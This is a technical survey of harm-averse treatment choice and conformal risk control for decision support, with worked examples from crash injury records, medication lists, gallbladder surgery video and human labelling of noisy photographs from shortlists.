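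The dependence on the default can still lead a clinic to choose a treatment that is worse on average. Sawant and Stensrud offer a second scale on which the six outcomes, from worst to best, have utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10. Expected utility is then 4.17 for no treatment, 6 for strong antibiotics and 5 for weak ones. With γ = 3 and independent outcomes, a clinic whose default is no treatment gives strong antibiotics an expected harm of 0.83 and a score of 6 − 3 × 0.83 = 3.5, so it leaves its patients untreated. Clinics that already give weak or strong antibiotics also keep their current treatment. The three clinics therefore treat the same patient differently despite having the same evidence, utilities and harm aversion, and two of them do not choose the treatment with the highest expected utility.

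### The case for plain expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud recommend an interventionist definition, under which a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard of care. Once a clinic has fixed its utilities, this definition always ranks treatments consistently. It also needs only the average result of each treatment, which a trial provides, so clinics can use it without guessing how a patient's outcomes under two treatments are related. Detailed patient information may narrow the range of possible harm, but Sawant and Stensrud expect it to help less when there are more than two outcomes.

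Sawant and Stensrud argue that difficult trade-offs should be handled through the utility scale. A doctor who wants above all to prevent deaths can give every form of survival the same utility. The ranking of treatments then depends heavily on the scale. On the second scale, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. On a third, with utilities of 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the order is reversed, with scores of 6.67 for no treatment, 5.83 for weak antibiotics and 5 for strong ones. On both scales, death is the worst outcome and a cure without side effects is the best. They show that some such scale exists for every possible ranking of the three treatments, and leave the choice between scales to existing work on measuring preferences, such as quality-adjusted life years.

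Beckers and colleagues give a reason to doubt that expected utility is sufficient. In their example, a healthy man walks past a hospital where five patients will each die without a different organ. If only the number of lives matters, the hospital should kill him and use his organs to save the five. But if harm is measured against a default in which everyone continues in their current state of health, taking his organs harms him, while leaving him alone harms nobody.

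They also describe a recent dispute in precision medicine about the same issue. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard rule of treating patients if treatment improves the average outcome. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want harm to count for more than benefit. For a choice between one treatment and none, with survival or death as the only outcomes, the standard rule is to treat when the probability of benefit exceeds the probability of harm. The alternative, as Beckers and colleagues reconstruct it, is to treat when the probability of benefit exceeds 1 + γ times the probability of harm, which is the same as the standard rule when γ is zero.

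In Richens and colleagues' example, 80% of patients survive with either treatment, so expected utility based on the trial results alone is the same for both. A doctor who prefers treatment 1 must know that it never kills anyone. The survival rates do not show this, so the knowledge would have to come from outside the trial, for example from the drug's chemistry. It would fix e at 0 for treatment 1, but the harm of treatment 2 could still lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2.

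## Limiting severity-weighted error in crash records, drug lists and surgical video

The screening clinic's boundaries work only if the probability p is right. Conformal risk control uses a system's errors on past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss on a new case below a stated limit, even if the system's probabilities are wrong.

The method usually applies to prediction sets, which are shortlists of possible labels given instead of a single answer. The loss can be a severity-weighted penalty for omitting the true label, counterfactual harm, or the penalty for an action that someone chooses from the set.

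### Setting the threshold from past errors

The sets must first be nested, meaning that raising a parameter λ can add labels to a set but never remove one. For example, if a model scores each label between 0 and 1, the set could contain every label with a score of at least 1 − λ. At λ = 1, the set contains all labels.

The loss must never increase as the set of labels grows. A loss for omitting the true label meets this condition, because adding labels cannot remove the true one. The loss must also have a known maximum, B, and equal zero when the set contains every label.

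The next step needs n calibration cases, which have known labels and played no part in training the model. For each λ, let R(λ) be the average loss on these cases. The rule picks the smallest λ for which

n/(n+1) · R(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α.

Multiplying by n + 1 shows that the total calibration loss plus B must not exceed (n + 1)α. With 99 calibration cases, B = 1 and α = 0.05, this limit is 5. The new case accounts for 1 of the 5, so at most 4 of the 99 sets may omit the true label.

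The rule reserves B for the new case because that case's loss isn't known in advance. If it were known, we could choose the smallest λ that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 cases at or below α. If the new case is no different in kind from the others, its expected loss at that λ is the same as theirs, so it is also at most α. The actual rule uses the worst possible loss for the new case, so its λ is at least as large and the resulting loss is no higher. Angelopoulos and colleagues published this result in 2024.

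The argument assumes exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 cases is equally likely. Related cases can break this assumption. *CHOIR* (Rafe and Das, 2026), a study of injuries in Texas crashes, keeps only one driver from each crash because people in the same crash share a speed, a road and an impact. A change of place or time can also break the assumption, so a threshold from one hospital carries no guarantee at another.

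The guarantee also applies only to the average loss over new cases and possible calibration samples, so the loss can exceed the limit at a particular threshold or within a particular group of cases.

Assuming the maximum loss for a new case leaves part of the risk limit unused, since most new cases have a smaller loss. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, tested this on CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes. With 50 calibration images and a risk limit of 15%, the standard rule had an average risk of 14.21%. Their method redistributes the unused risk, which raised the average risk to 14.95% and cut the average prediction set from 10.77 labels to 8.92.

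### What large weights cost in data

Severity weights enter through the loss. If omitting a minor condition costs 1 and omitting a fatal one costs 100, then B is 100. Even if the system makes no errors on the calibration cases, the rule still requires B/(n + 1) ≤ α, so

n ≥ B/α − 1.

With α = 0.05, this minimum is 1,999 cases, compared with 19 if every omission has a weight of 1. A clinic with fewer cases has to list every condition for every patient, and one with exactly 1,999 cannot allow any omissions in its calibration cases. Allowing each minor omission requires another 20 cases, and allowing each fatal one requires another 2,000.

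Dividing every weight by 100 does not reduce the number of cases needed, because it lowers B to 1 but also lowers the equivalent limit to 0.0005. The clinic could keep the weights and raise α to 5, which would bring the minimum back to 19 cases, but the system could then omit a fatal condition in 5% of all cases. At α = 0.05 it can do so in at most one case in 2,000, and this stricter limit requires the extra data.

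### Injury levels in crash records

Rafe and Das apply these ideas to the five injury levels that American police record after a crash: no injury, possible injury, non-incapacitating injury, incapacitating injury and death. Their sample contains 4.04 million Texas drivers from 2017 to 2023, with about 809,000 set aside for calibration and 810,000 for testing. The sets are meant for checking injury models against completed records.

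Each set contains consecutive severity levels. A level's score is the predicted probability of all milder levels or of all more severe levels, whichever is larger, and the set includes every level whose score is at most the threshold λ. Suppose a model gives the five levels, from no injury to death, probabilities of 80%, 10%, 6%, 3% and 1%. Their scores are 0.20, 0.80, 0.90, 0.96 and 0.99. With a threshold of 0.85, the set contains "no injury" and "possible injury". It includes death only if the threshold is at least 0.99.

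In the severity-weighted version, the loss for a set that omits the recorded level is that level's cost divided by the cost of a death, with both taken from a federal scale of crash costs. A set that omits a recorded death therefore has a loss of 1, whether its highest level is "no injury" or "incapacitating injury".

The limit on average loss has to be very small to have any effect. Most drivers are unhurt, so a system that omitted the recorded injury level every time would have an average loss of only about 0.005, and a limit of 0.05 would allow it.

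A limit on omitted deaths alone is easy to misread for the same reason. About 0.31% of the test drivers died. An α of 0.001 allows the system to omit one death per thousand cases, or up to 32% of all deaths. Keeping omissions below 10% of deaths requires an α of 0.00031 and therefore at least 3,225 calibration cases.

These limits apply to the injury the police recorded. Rafe and Das cite studies in which crash reports and linked medical records agreed only about half the time. To extend the weighted limit to the medical injury, they allow for 2% of reports being wrong by more than an assumed margin. In the worst case, each of those reports misses a death, which adds 0.02 to the limit. This addition alone is four times the loss from omitting everything, so the extended limit is useless.

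Rafe and Das also tested an unweighted limit, under which at most 10% of sets may omit the recorded level. They compared a single threshold for all drivers with a separate one for each of four groups. The results below are for the ordered logit, a standard statistical model for ranked outcomes.

| Drivers | Number tested | Sets containing the recorded level, one threshold | Sets containing the recorded level, separate thresholds | Average levels per set, separate thresholds |
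|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcyclists | 8,530 | 84.1% | 90.0% | 3.61 |
| Not wearing a seat belt or other restraint | 10,335 | 82.2% | 90.0% | 3.77 |
| Rural roads, 55 mph or more | 91,805 | 87.4% | 89.9% | 2.03 |
| All others | 699,412 | 90.5% | 90.0% | 1.42 |
| Everyone | 810,082 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 1.54 |

The single threshold meets the 90% target overall because the last group makes up 86% of the sample. Separate thresholds bring every group to about 90% for all seven models in the study. But a set containing almost four of the five levels gives little information about how badly an unrestrained driver was hurt.

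One of the seven models, a form of gradient boosting, gave extra weight to rare, severe injuries during training, which made its results worse. With a single threshold, its sets contained the recorded level for only 37.4% of unrestrained drivers, and its probabilities were much less accurate than those of the other models. This fits Elkan's advice to apply the costs after training.

Separate thresholds also protect only the groups they are defined for. When Rafe and Das set a separate threshold for each injury level instead of for each group of drivers, the ordered logit model's prediction sets contained the recorded level for 63% of unrestrained drivers, and the average set size more than doubled, to 3.5 levels.

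### Drug lists and the nearest match

In the crash study, an omission carries the same penalty whatever the set contains. In *Severity-Controlled Prediction Sets for Medication Recommendation*, Gu, Yu and colleagues (2026) instead make the penalty depend on how closely a list of recommended drugs matches the missing one. They use the Anatomical Therapeutic Chemical classification, a tree in which the World Health Organization sorts drugs by the part of the body they act on, their use and their chemistry.

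The study records each drug by its chemical subgroup, at the fourth level of the tree. If a prescribed drug and a listed drug share their first d levels, the severity of the mismatch is 1 − d/4. The prescribed drug is then scored against its closest match on the list. Suppose a doctor prescribed metformin, a diabetes drug in the biguanide subgroup. The severity depends on the closest drug that the system listed:

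| Closest drug on the list | Shared levels | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Another biguanide | 4 | 0 |
| Another glucose-lowering drug that is not insulin | 3 | 0.25 |
| Insulin | 2 | 0.5 |
| A drug for constipation | 1 | 0.75 |
| A painkiller | 0 | 1 |

In the table, listing a laxative wrongly makes omitting a diabetes drug look less severe, because both belong to the group for the digestive tract and metabolism. The measure also ignores how much the patient needs the missing drug. Gu and colleagues say the link between their measure and clinical harm needs further study.

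The loss also doesn't penalize listing a drug that could hurt the patient. The standard rule requires a loss that never rises as the list grows, and such a penalty would break this condition.

A patient's average severity can be low even when the list misses a drug completely. If a list matches nine of ten prescribed drugs exactly and has nothing close to the tenth, the average is only 0.1. Gu and colleagues also limit upper-quantile severity, which in their main setting is the average over the worst-matched quarter of the patient's drugs. For ten drugs, that quarter is 2.5 drugs, so the upper-quantile severity is 1/2.5 = 0.4. For four drugs, it is a single drug, so the same omission gives a severity of 1. The limit applies to the average across patients, so the severity for some patients can be much higher.

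The data come from 19,135 patients at a Boston hospital. A language model, fine-tuned on data from 60% of the patients, scored the 300 most common chemical subgroups for each patient's latest admission. The threshold was set on data from another 20% of patients and tested on the rest.

| Severity limited | Limit α | Severity in the test | Average length of list | Prescribed drugs that were listed | Listed drugs that were prescribed |
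|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.125 | 0.122 | 28.5 | 81% | 32% |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.244 | 16.4 | 66% | 44% |
| Average | 0.35 | 0.347 | 11.7 | 55% | 52% |
| Worst quarter | 0.125 | 0.111 | 62.9 | 95% | 17% |
| Worst quarter | 0.25 | 0.234 | 40.8 | 89% | 24% |
| Worst quarter | 0.35 | 0.345 | 30.9 | 83% | 30% |

All six results were below their limits. When the average was limited to 0.25, severity in the worst quarter was 0.62. Bringing the worst quarter down to 0.25 made the drug lists two and a half times as long, and three-quarters of the drugs on them were ones the doctor had not prescribed.

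Severity weighting did not produce better lists of the same length. Listing the 16 highest-scoring drugs for every patient gave an average severity of 0.221, compared with 0.244 for the calibrated lists, although a larger share of the drugs on the calibrated lists were correct. Limiting the unweighted share of missed drugs produced identical lists once Gu and colleagues matched the average length, because both limits adjust a threshold on the same scores and so change only where the list stops. The advantage of the severity limit is that a hospital can set the threshold by stating how much mismatch it will tolerate.

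The study also shows that a guarantee that holds on average still allows individual thresholds to exceed the limit. Gu and colleagues set the limit at 0.25 and drew 100 small calibration samples at each of three sizes, from 25 to 100 patients. On the test patients, between 38% and 41% of the resulting thresholds exceeded the limit without the allowance for the new case, compared with between 13% and 28% with it.

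### Confirming a safe view in gallbladder surgery

Surgeons who remove a gallbladder through small incisions risk cutting the bile duct, usually because they mistake it for another structure. Before placing the first clip, they are supposed to reach the critical view of safety, which means clearing the surrounding tissue, separating the lower third of the gallbladder from the liver and seeing exactly two structures enter the gallbladder. *When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) studies a system that analyzes the surgical video and either confirms this view or prompts the surgeon to check again. Raising the system's confirmation threshold makes false confirmations rarer, much as a larger prediction set makes omissions rarer.

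Xiang and colleagues used 1,000 videos from 54 institutions, 700 for development and 300 for testing. Three experts from a pool of 20 rated each video, and the majority decided whether the view was sufficient. They call an insufficient video disputed if one of its three experts thought it met every criterion. Of the 495 insufficient development videos, 135 were disputed.

With the average false-confirmation rate limited to 10%, the main version of the system falsely confirmed 9.9% of all insufficient development videos, but 20.7% of the disputed ones and 5.8% of the rest. The rate is higher for disputed videos because a system that has learned to judge like an expert gives higher scores to videos that some experts would pass. If the overall rate stays at 10%, improving the system on clear videos allows more errors on disputed ones. Xiang and colleagues calculate that halving the false-confirmation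 rate on clear videos from 6% to 3% would raise the rate on disputed videos from 21% to 29%.

Under an idealised model of how panels form, this trade-off provably gets worse as a system recovers expert judgement more precisely. The evidence from real systems is weaker. Among 11 versions, the more accurate ones tended to confirm more disputed videos, with a rank correlation of 0.89, but the 95% confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.92) includes zero. In the final test, the less accurate of two versions made more of these errors.

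Xiang and colleagues applied severity weights, counting a false confirmation of a disputed video 5 or 11 times as heavily as one of a clear video, and used conformal risk control on the weighted loss. The false-confirmation rate on disputed videos stayed between 0.16 and 0.19. They explain that the weights shift the average towards disputed videos, but the rule still limits only an average.

They then set separate 10% error limits for all insufficient videos, for disputed ones and for six groups defined by equipment vendor or country. Another 10% limit covers premature confirmations, which come before the experts could see the full view. To certify a threshold, they count the errors in each group and calculate how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were 10%. The threshold passes if this probability is at most 10% in every group. For example, at most 8 of the 135 disputed videos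 (5.9%) may be falsely confirmed. If the calibration videos are representative, all the limits then hold together with at least 90% probability.

Xiang and colleagues measure benefit by timely sensitivity, the share of sufficient videos that the system confirms, but not prematurely. The development results for the main version are below.

| Rule | False confirmations, all insufficient videos | False confirmations, disputed videos | Timely sensitivity |
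|---|---|---|---|
| One limit on the average | 0.099 | 0.207 | 0.332 |
| Separate limits that hold on average | 0.034 | 0.104 | 0.180 |
| Separate certified limits | 0.016 | 0.052 | 0.107 |

Certification lowers sensitivity only because of the limit on disputed videos. Certifying only the overall rate left timely sensitivity at 0.332, and adding the limit for disputed videos reduced it to 0.107. The rule in the middle row is a compromise, but it broke at least one limit 32% of the time when Xiang and colleagues repeated the calibration on 1,000 resampled sets of videos, compared with 1.6% for the certified rule.

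The thresholds for the final test were fixed before the labels were downloaded. Certified limits reduced false confirmations of disputed videos from 8 of 39 to 2 of 39, but timely sensitivity fell from 35% to 10%. With only 39 disputed videos, the true rate of false confirmation under the certified limits could still be as high as 15%.

The system is also far from useful in an operating theatre, and no surgeon has used it. Seven of its 15 confirmations under the certified rule were wrong. The limits apply to the share of insufficient videos that the system confirms. Most of the test videos were insufficient, so even a low rate produced almost as many false confirmations as true ones.

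### When a separate limit is better

A limit α on the average weighted error protects a severe class only in proportion to how common it is. If the class makes up a share s of cases and its errors have weight w, the error rate within it can reach α/(s · w) when the system makes no other errors. Suppose 1% of a clinic's patients have a fatal condition, omitting it has weight 20 and α is 0.1. The system could omit the condition for half of these patients and still meet the limit, since 0.1/(0.01 × 20) = 0.5.

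Raising the weight to 100 lowers this ceiling to 10%. But if the condition later becomes half as common, the ceiling doubles to 20% at the same weight. A separate 10% limit on patients with the condition does not depend on how common it is.

A separate limit that holds on average needs about as much data as the weighted rule. With a weight of 100 and α = 0.1, the weighted rule needs at least 999 patients, about ten of whom would have the condition. The separate limit needs at least nine patients with the condition, or about 900 patients in all. Certifying it with 90% confidence takes at least 22 patients with the condition, or about 2,200 in all.

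*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes that software for reading invoices and bank statements should fail evaluation if its errors on critical fields, such as amounts and account numbers, might exceed a set limit, however well it reads everything else. The usual score counts wrong characters, so a misspelt word can count as much as a lost minus sign or an invoice for 1,250.00 that is read as 12,500.00. The paper is theoretical and tests no system.

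Suppose a batch contains 50 amounts and 950 descriptions. One system gets 5 amounts wrong and every description right, so its accuracy is 99.5%. Another gets every amount right and 10 descriptions wrong, so its accuracy is 99%. If a wrong amount counts three times as much as a wrong description, the second system does better, with a severity-weighted error of 10 against 15. If the second system got 20 descriptions wrong, it would do worse than the first. A limit of fewer than 5 wrong amounts would rule out the first system in both cases.

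Weights are still better when errors can offset each other. Elkan's bank can accept a loss on one card payment if the same policy earns more on others, because both are in dollars and the bank cares about the total. But more accurate predictions about car drivers don't help a motorcyclist, and correct warnings in other operations don't help a patient with a cut bile duct. A separate limit suits these cases, although it applies no matter how much performance suffers elsewhere. The surgical system had to meet its limit on disputed videos even though this removed two-thirds of its timely confirmations.

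A strict limit also requires many examples of the severe class. Lonkar points out that a system with no observed errors can still have a substantial error rate. By Xiang and colleagues' formula, certifying a 1% limit with 90% confidence takes at least 230 cases from the class without an error, so their 135 disputed videos were too few.

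## Naming noisy photographs from a shortlist

In the crash, drug and surgery studies, the loss depended on the system's output and the true answer, but not on what a person would have concluded without the system. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) take that unaided conclusion into account in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. They study people who name the object in a distorted photograph by choosing from a shortlist of labels. The default for comparison is the same person choosing from all the labels without the system.

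The shortlist contains the label that a classifier scores highest and any other label it scores at 1 − λ or more. At λ = 0 the shortlist has one label, so the person has no choice, and at λ = 1 it has every label, so the person is in effect working alone.

People must choose from the shortlist even if they think the right label is missing. If a photograph shows an oven and the list offers only "clock" and "car", someone who recognises the oven will still get it wrong. The rule is this strict so that people don't have to judge when to trust the system. In *Designing Decision Support Systems using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) compared it with a lenient version that added an "Other" option, which let people pick a label that was not on the list. People were more accurate under the strict rule at all the competitive thresholds.

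### Measuring harm before anyone uses the system

Let ŷ be the label a person gives alone and ŷ_λ the label the same person would give with the shortlist. The harm is

max{0, 1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ_λ = y]},

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The harm is therefore 1 if the person would be right alone and wrong with the shortlist, and 0 in every other case. Its average, H(λ), is the share of cases in which the shortlist would turn a right answer into a wrong one.

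Richens and colleagues start from the action someone took and ask what would have happened under the default. For a shortlist, this means deploying the system, then estimating what each person would have answered alone. Straitouri and colleagues object that measuring harm this way may cause it. They instead start from the answers people gave alone and ask what would have happened with the shortlist.

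The two definitions give the same number when averaged over the same people and photographs, but they require different data. Suppose the true label is off the shortlist. If a person worked alone, we know whether they were right, and the strict rule guarantees that they would have been wrong with the shortlist, so we know the harm exactly. We can't determine the harm for someone who used the shortlist, because we know only that they were wrong, not whether they would have been right alone.

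### Two assumptions about shorter lists

The answers people give without a shortlist do not determine how they would answer with one that includes the true label. Someone who picks "oven" from 16 labels might hesitate and choose "car" if the shortlist offers only those two.

Counterfactual monotonicity rules this out. It holds that a person who picks the true label from a longer list would also have picked it from any shorter list that contains it, with everything else unchanged. Anyone who is right alone is then right with every shortlist that includes the true label, so the harm is

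1[ŷ = y and y is off the shortlist].

No experiment can test this assumption directly, because a person can see a photograph for the first time only once. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez offer indirect evidence from a search for the most accurate threshold. Their algorithms used the assumption to learn more from each answer. If someone correctly picked "oven" from eight labels, for example, the algorithms recorded a success for every shorter list that included "oven". Over 1,080 photographs, they lost less accuracy while searching than versions that did not make these inferences. The researchers suggest that the assumption may therefore hold approximately. But they found that performance declines only gradually as violations become more common, so the good results don't rule out a fair number of violations.

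Interventional monotonicity is the weaker assumption that, for any photograph, people are on average at least as likely to pick the true label from a shorter list that contains it as from a longer one. An experiment can test this by giving different people different lists. Straitouri and colleagues had too few answers to test each photograph separately, so they grouped photographs by true label and difficulty. Shorter lists raised accuracy except on easy photographs.

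*Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) similarly assumes that, when a system gives a single prediction, a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than a wrong one. It describes a trial of two models that could refute this. The assumption is false if, in cases where only the first model is right, outcomes are better with the second.

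The weaker assumption leaves the amount of harm uncertain. Suppose 70% of people name a photograph correctly alone and 80% do so with a shortlist that includes the true label. The list may have corrected 10% of people and misled nobody, or it may have corrected all 30% who would have been wrong alone and misled another 20% who would have been right. The list could therefore have harmed anywhere from 0 to 20% of people, and clinical trials leave the same uncertainty about how many patients a treatment harms.

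Straitouri and colleagues prove that, under interventional monotonicity,

P(right alone, truth off the list) ≤ H(λ) ≤ P(right alone, truth off the list) + P(wrong alone, truth on the list).

The lower limit is the harm under counterfactual monotonicity. The extra term in the upper limit covers cases where the true label is on the list. The share of people harmed in these cases cannot exceed the share who are wrong with the list, which by assumption is no larger than the share who are wrong without it. In the example, the upper limit is 30% instead of 20% because it uses only the answers people gave alone.

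In practice, the upper limit can be too high to be useful. With one classifier and the most distorted photographs in the study, it was about 0.23 at every threshold, even at λ = 1, where the list contains every label and the true harm is zero. People working alone were wrong about 23% of the time, and at λ = 1 all of these errors count towards the upper limit. At lower thresholds, some true labels drop off the list. Each such case raises the upper limit if the person was right alone and lowers it if they were wrong, and these effects roughly cancelled out. For this classifier, the assumption that an experiment can test is therefore too weak to guarantee a harm limit of 0.05 or even 0.2.

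### Keeping harm below a limit

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the harm formula can be used as the loss in conformal risk control, since it never rises as the list grows and is zero when the list contains every label. The calibration data must include the answer each person gave alone, and a case counts towards the limit only if that answer was right and the true label is missing from the list. Conformal risk control then picks the smallest threshold λ that meets the limit α. Every larger λ also meets it, so a designer can choose the most accurate of these thresholds.

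A limit on harm is looser than a limit, with the same α, on how often the list omits the true label. Omitting the true label does no harm by this definition if the person would have been wrong anyway, so the list can be short for photographs that people cannot name.

Under interventional monotonicity alone, the rule must keep the upper bound on harm below α. The bound has two terms, and a longer list lowers the first but raises the second. Straitouri and colleagues split α into two parts, one for each term. The first part sets a minimum for the threshold λ and the second sets a maximum. Any threshold between them keeps the bound below α, but if the minimum is above the maximum, no threshold does.

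### What the photographs showed

Mark Steyvers and colleagues collected the first dataset, which contains 32,431 answers from 145 people working alone. The photographs came from 1,200 originals in 16 categories, including bears, bottles and ovens, each distorted at four noise levels. Straitouri and colleagues tested five classifiers on the three lower levels and left out the highest because people did poorly on it.

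| Share of photographs named correctly | Noise level 80 | Noise level 95 | Noise level 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 90.0% | 86.0% | 77.1% |
| VGG19 | 89.1% | 88.0% | 84.6% |
| DenseNet161 | 89.2% | 86.8% | 83.0% |
| GoogleNet | 80.2% | 77.5% | 72.2% |
| ResNet152 | 80.4% | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| AlexNet | 78.4% | 74.5% | 69.1% |

Nobody in this dataset used a shortlist, so the accuracies with shortlists are simulated. Straitouri and colleagues predicted people's choices with a statistical model based on how often people working alone confused each pair of labels. They modeled the easier and harder halves of the photographs separately. The 77.1% figure for people at noise level 110 is also simulated.

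The second dataset, from the earlier study by Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez, contains real choices from shortlists, with 194,407 answers from 2,751 people recruited online. It covers the photographs at noise level 110 and every shortlist that could be built from VGG19's scores. People working alone were right 76.0% of the time in this study. The real accuracies differed from the simulated ones but followed the same trend. In both datasets, harm is estimated from the formula, assuming counterfactual monotonicity.

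Straitouri and colleagues used 10% of the photographs for calibration and the rest for testing, and repeated this with 50 random splits. They tried harm limits of 0.01 and 0.05. Every threshold below 1 caused some harm. The thresholds the method accepted usually met the limit, but it also rejected many that would have met it.

The most accurate shortlists exceeded the harm limit of α = 0.01 with all five classifiers, three of which were less accurate than people at noise level 110. But the thresholds that produced these shortlists had harm close to 0.01, and the method accepted such thresholds more often with larger calibration sets. A limit of 0.05 easily allows them. At the two lower noise levels, there was hardly any trade-off between accuracy and harm.

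These results come from members of the public and one set of photographs. A doctor choosing from a list of diseases may behave differently, and the errors would have very different consequences.

### Which later studies account for severity

Straitouri and colleagues count all errors as equally harmful and suggest severity weights as future work. Their method limits what Li and colleagues call the harm rate, the share of people harmed. With severity weights, it would limit the harm value, which also reflects how much each person loses.

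Some later work still compares the system with the person working alone but drops the severity weights. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification*, Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2025) let the person propose a set of labels before the system produces the final set. They limit how often the system drops a true label that the person had included. If each person proposes a single label and 77.1% of those labels are right, limiting harm to 5% across all cases is equivalent to letting the system drop the true label in at most about 6.5% of the cases the person had right.

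The smallest sets that meet Noorani and colleagues' requirements use one score threshold for labels the person proposed and another for the rest, so the system can keep a proposed label that it would not have added itself. Straitouri and colleagues' shortlist cannot do this because the system makes it without the person's answer. But Noorani and colleagues treat losing any true label as equally bad.

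A follow-up study, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to conversations with several rounds and lets users define harm with a yes-or-no rule. A rule might protect the true label if the person proposed it at any point, or only if they proposed it in the last two rounds. Tightening or loosening the limits changed people's accuracy predictably in a simulated diagnosis task and an experiment with visual puzzles.

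The rule can depend on the true label, so a hospital could apply it only to dangerous diseases. This would protect those diagnoses, but a yes-or-no rule cannot express that losing one diagnosis is 20 times as bad as losing another.

Other work accounts for severity but does not make a comparison with the person working alone. Rafe and Das weight an omitted injury level by its cost, whether or not a police officer would have recorded it correctly without help. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) limits how often a severe condition leads to a harmful action, but it also lacks this comparison.

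### Weights that depend on the true class

Severity weights can be added to the shortlist study as follows. This extension is original working and not a published result.

Let the harm be the increase in cost caused by the shortlist:

max{0, L(y, ŷ_λ) − L(y, ŷ)}.

Suppose first that the cost depends only on the true class, so that every wrong answer costs w(y) and the right answer costs nothing. Someone who is wrong alone already pays w(y), and the shortlist cannot make this worse. Someone who is right alone loses w(y) if the shortlist makes them wrong. Under counterfactual monotonicity, this happens only if the true label is off the list, so the loss is

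w(y) · 1[ŷ = y and y is off the shortlist].

This is the original formula multiplied by the weight, so conformal risk control still applies, with the largest weight as B. The limit α is now an average cost per case instead of a share of people.

The bounds under interventional monotonicity also hold when errors are weighted by severity. Straitouri and colleagues state the monotonicity assumption separately for each true label, so every case in both bounds can be multiplied by w(y).

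### When some wrong answers are worse than others

The formula fails if the cost depends on both the true and the chosen label. Suppose a patient has melanoma and the doctor, working alone, would diagnose another skin cancer. This error costs 1, because the patient still sees a specialist. If the shortlist offers only "mole" and "wart", the doctor has to choose a harmless condition, which costs 20. The shortlist therefore causes a harm of 19, but the formula gives zero because the doctor would have been wrong without it too.

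The same can happen when the true label is on the list. If the list includes "melanoma" and "mole", the doctor may still choose "mole" for a melanoma. Counterfactual monotonicity doesn't help here because it doesn't constrain which wrong label a person will choose.

Assume instead that people keep their own label whenever the list still offers it. Harm is then possible only if that label is missing. In that case, the person must choose another label, which costs at most M(y), the highest cost of any answer when y is true. The harm is therefore at most

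(M(y) − L(y, ŷ)) · 1[ŷ is off the shortlist].

The next table shows this bound for the skin example, assuming that calling a mole a cancer has a cost of 1. The last column gives the class-weighted formula, where w(y) is the worst cost for condition y.

| True condition | Doctor's own label | Cost of that label | Greatest possible harm if it is off the list | Class-weighted formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
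| Melanoma | Melanoma | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Melanoma | Another skin cancer | 1 | 19 | 0 |
| Melanoma | Mole | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Mole | Mole | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Mole | Melanoma | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The bound meets the conditions for conformal risk control. M(y) − L(y, ŷ) is never negative and does not depend on λ. As λ increases, the person's label stays on the list once it is included, so the bound never increases. At λ = 1 the list contains every label and the bound is zero. The bound's maximum is known from the cost table, and computing the bound requires only the true label and the answer the person gave alone. If all wrong answers for a class cost the same, the bound reduces to the class-weighted formula.

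Replacing M(y) with the cost of the worst label on the current list could break the first condition. Suppose the doctor alone would correctly diagnose melanoma, and the list contains only "another skin cancer". The possible harm is 1. If a slightly larger λ adds "mole" but not yet "melanoma", the possible harm rises to 20.

A safe refinement replaces M(y) with the cost of the worst label that the classifier ranks above the person's own, and sets the bound to zero if the result is negative. If the person's label is off the list, every label on the list must rank above it, so the refined bound still covers the harm. The ranking does not change with λ, so the bound still cannot rise. Suppose the classifier ranks melanoma first, another skin cancer second and a mole third. A list that omits "another skin cancer" can then contain only "melanoma", which is correct, so the refined bound is 0, compared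 with 19 before.

The bound still holds if people correct their mistakes, as long as no one whose label is still on the list switches to a more costly one. The assumption that people keep any label still on the list is stronger than necessary but easier to test. It implies that the share of people who choose a given label cannot fall when other labels are removed, and an experiment can measure these shares. The data from Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez would allow such a test, but similar photographs would have to be grouped because there are only about ten answers for each pair of photograph and shortlist.

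There are reasons to expect some violations. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that it is unclear how guarantees about prediction sets relate to people's goals and strategies. A shortlist may also change how carefully people look. *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) gives a theoretical example of AI advice to someone who sorts cases into four categories. A correct answer is worth 30 in each of three serious categories and 5 in a routine one. The advice can lead the person to give more attention to the routine category and less to telling the serious ones apart, which saves effort but lowers the average value of their answers. If a shortlist had this effect, a doctor might miss a diagnosis they would have made alone, even though it was on the list.

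### Two systems that each harm five people

Suppose a clinic compares two shortlist systems on the same 1,000 cases, giving a benign error a weight of 1 and a serious one a weight of 20. Each system prevents some errors that people would make alone and causes others that they would not have made.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Benign errors removed | 45 | 25 |
| Benign errors added | 2 | 5 |
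| Serious errors added | 3 | 0 |
| Change in accuracy | +4 percentage points | +2 percentage points |
| People harmed | 5 | 5 |
| Weighted benefit | 45 | 25 |
| Weighted harm | 2 + 3 × 20 = 62 | 5 |
| Change in total cost | +17 | −20 |

A is more accurate than B. Each system harms 0.5% of people, so an unweighted harm limit of 1% allows both. But compared with people working alone, A raises the total cost of errors, while B lowers it.

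Greater harm aversion would not correct the ranking if all errors counted equally. A would score 45 − 5(1 + γ) and B would score 25 − 5(1 + γ), so A would lead by 20 for every value of γ. The measure of harm has to include the weights. With a limit of 0.05 weighted harm per case, A would fail at 0.062 and B would pass at 0.005.

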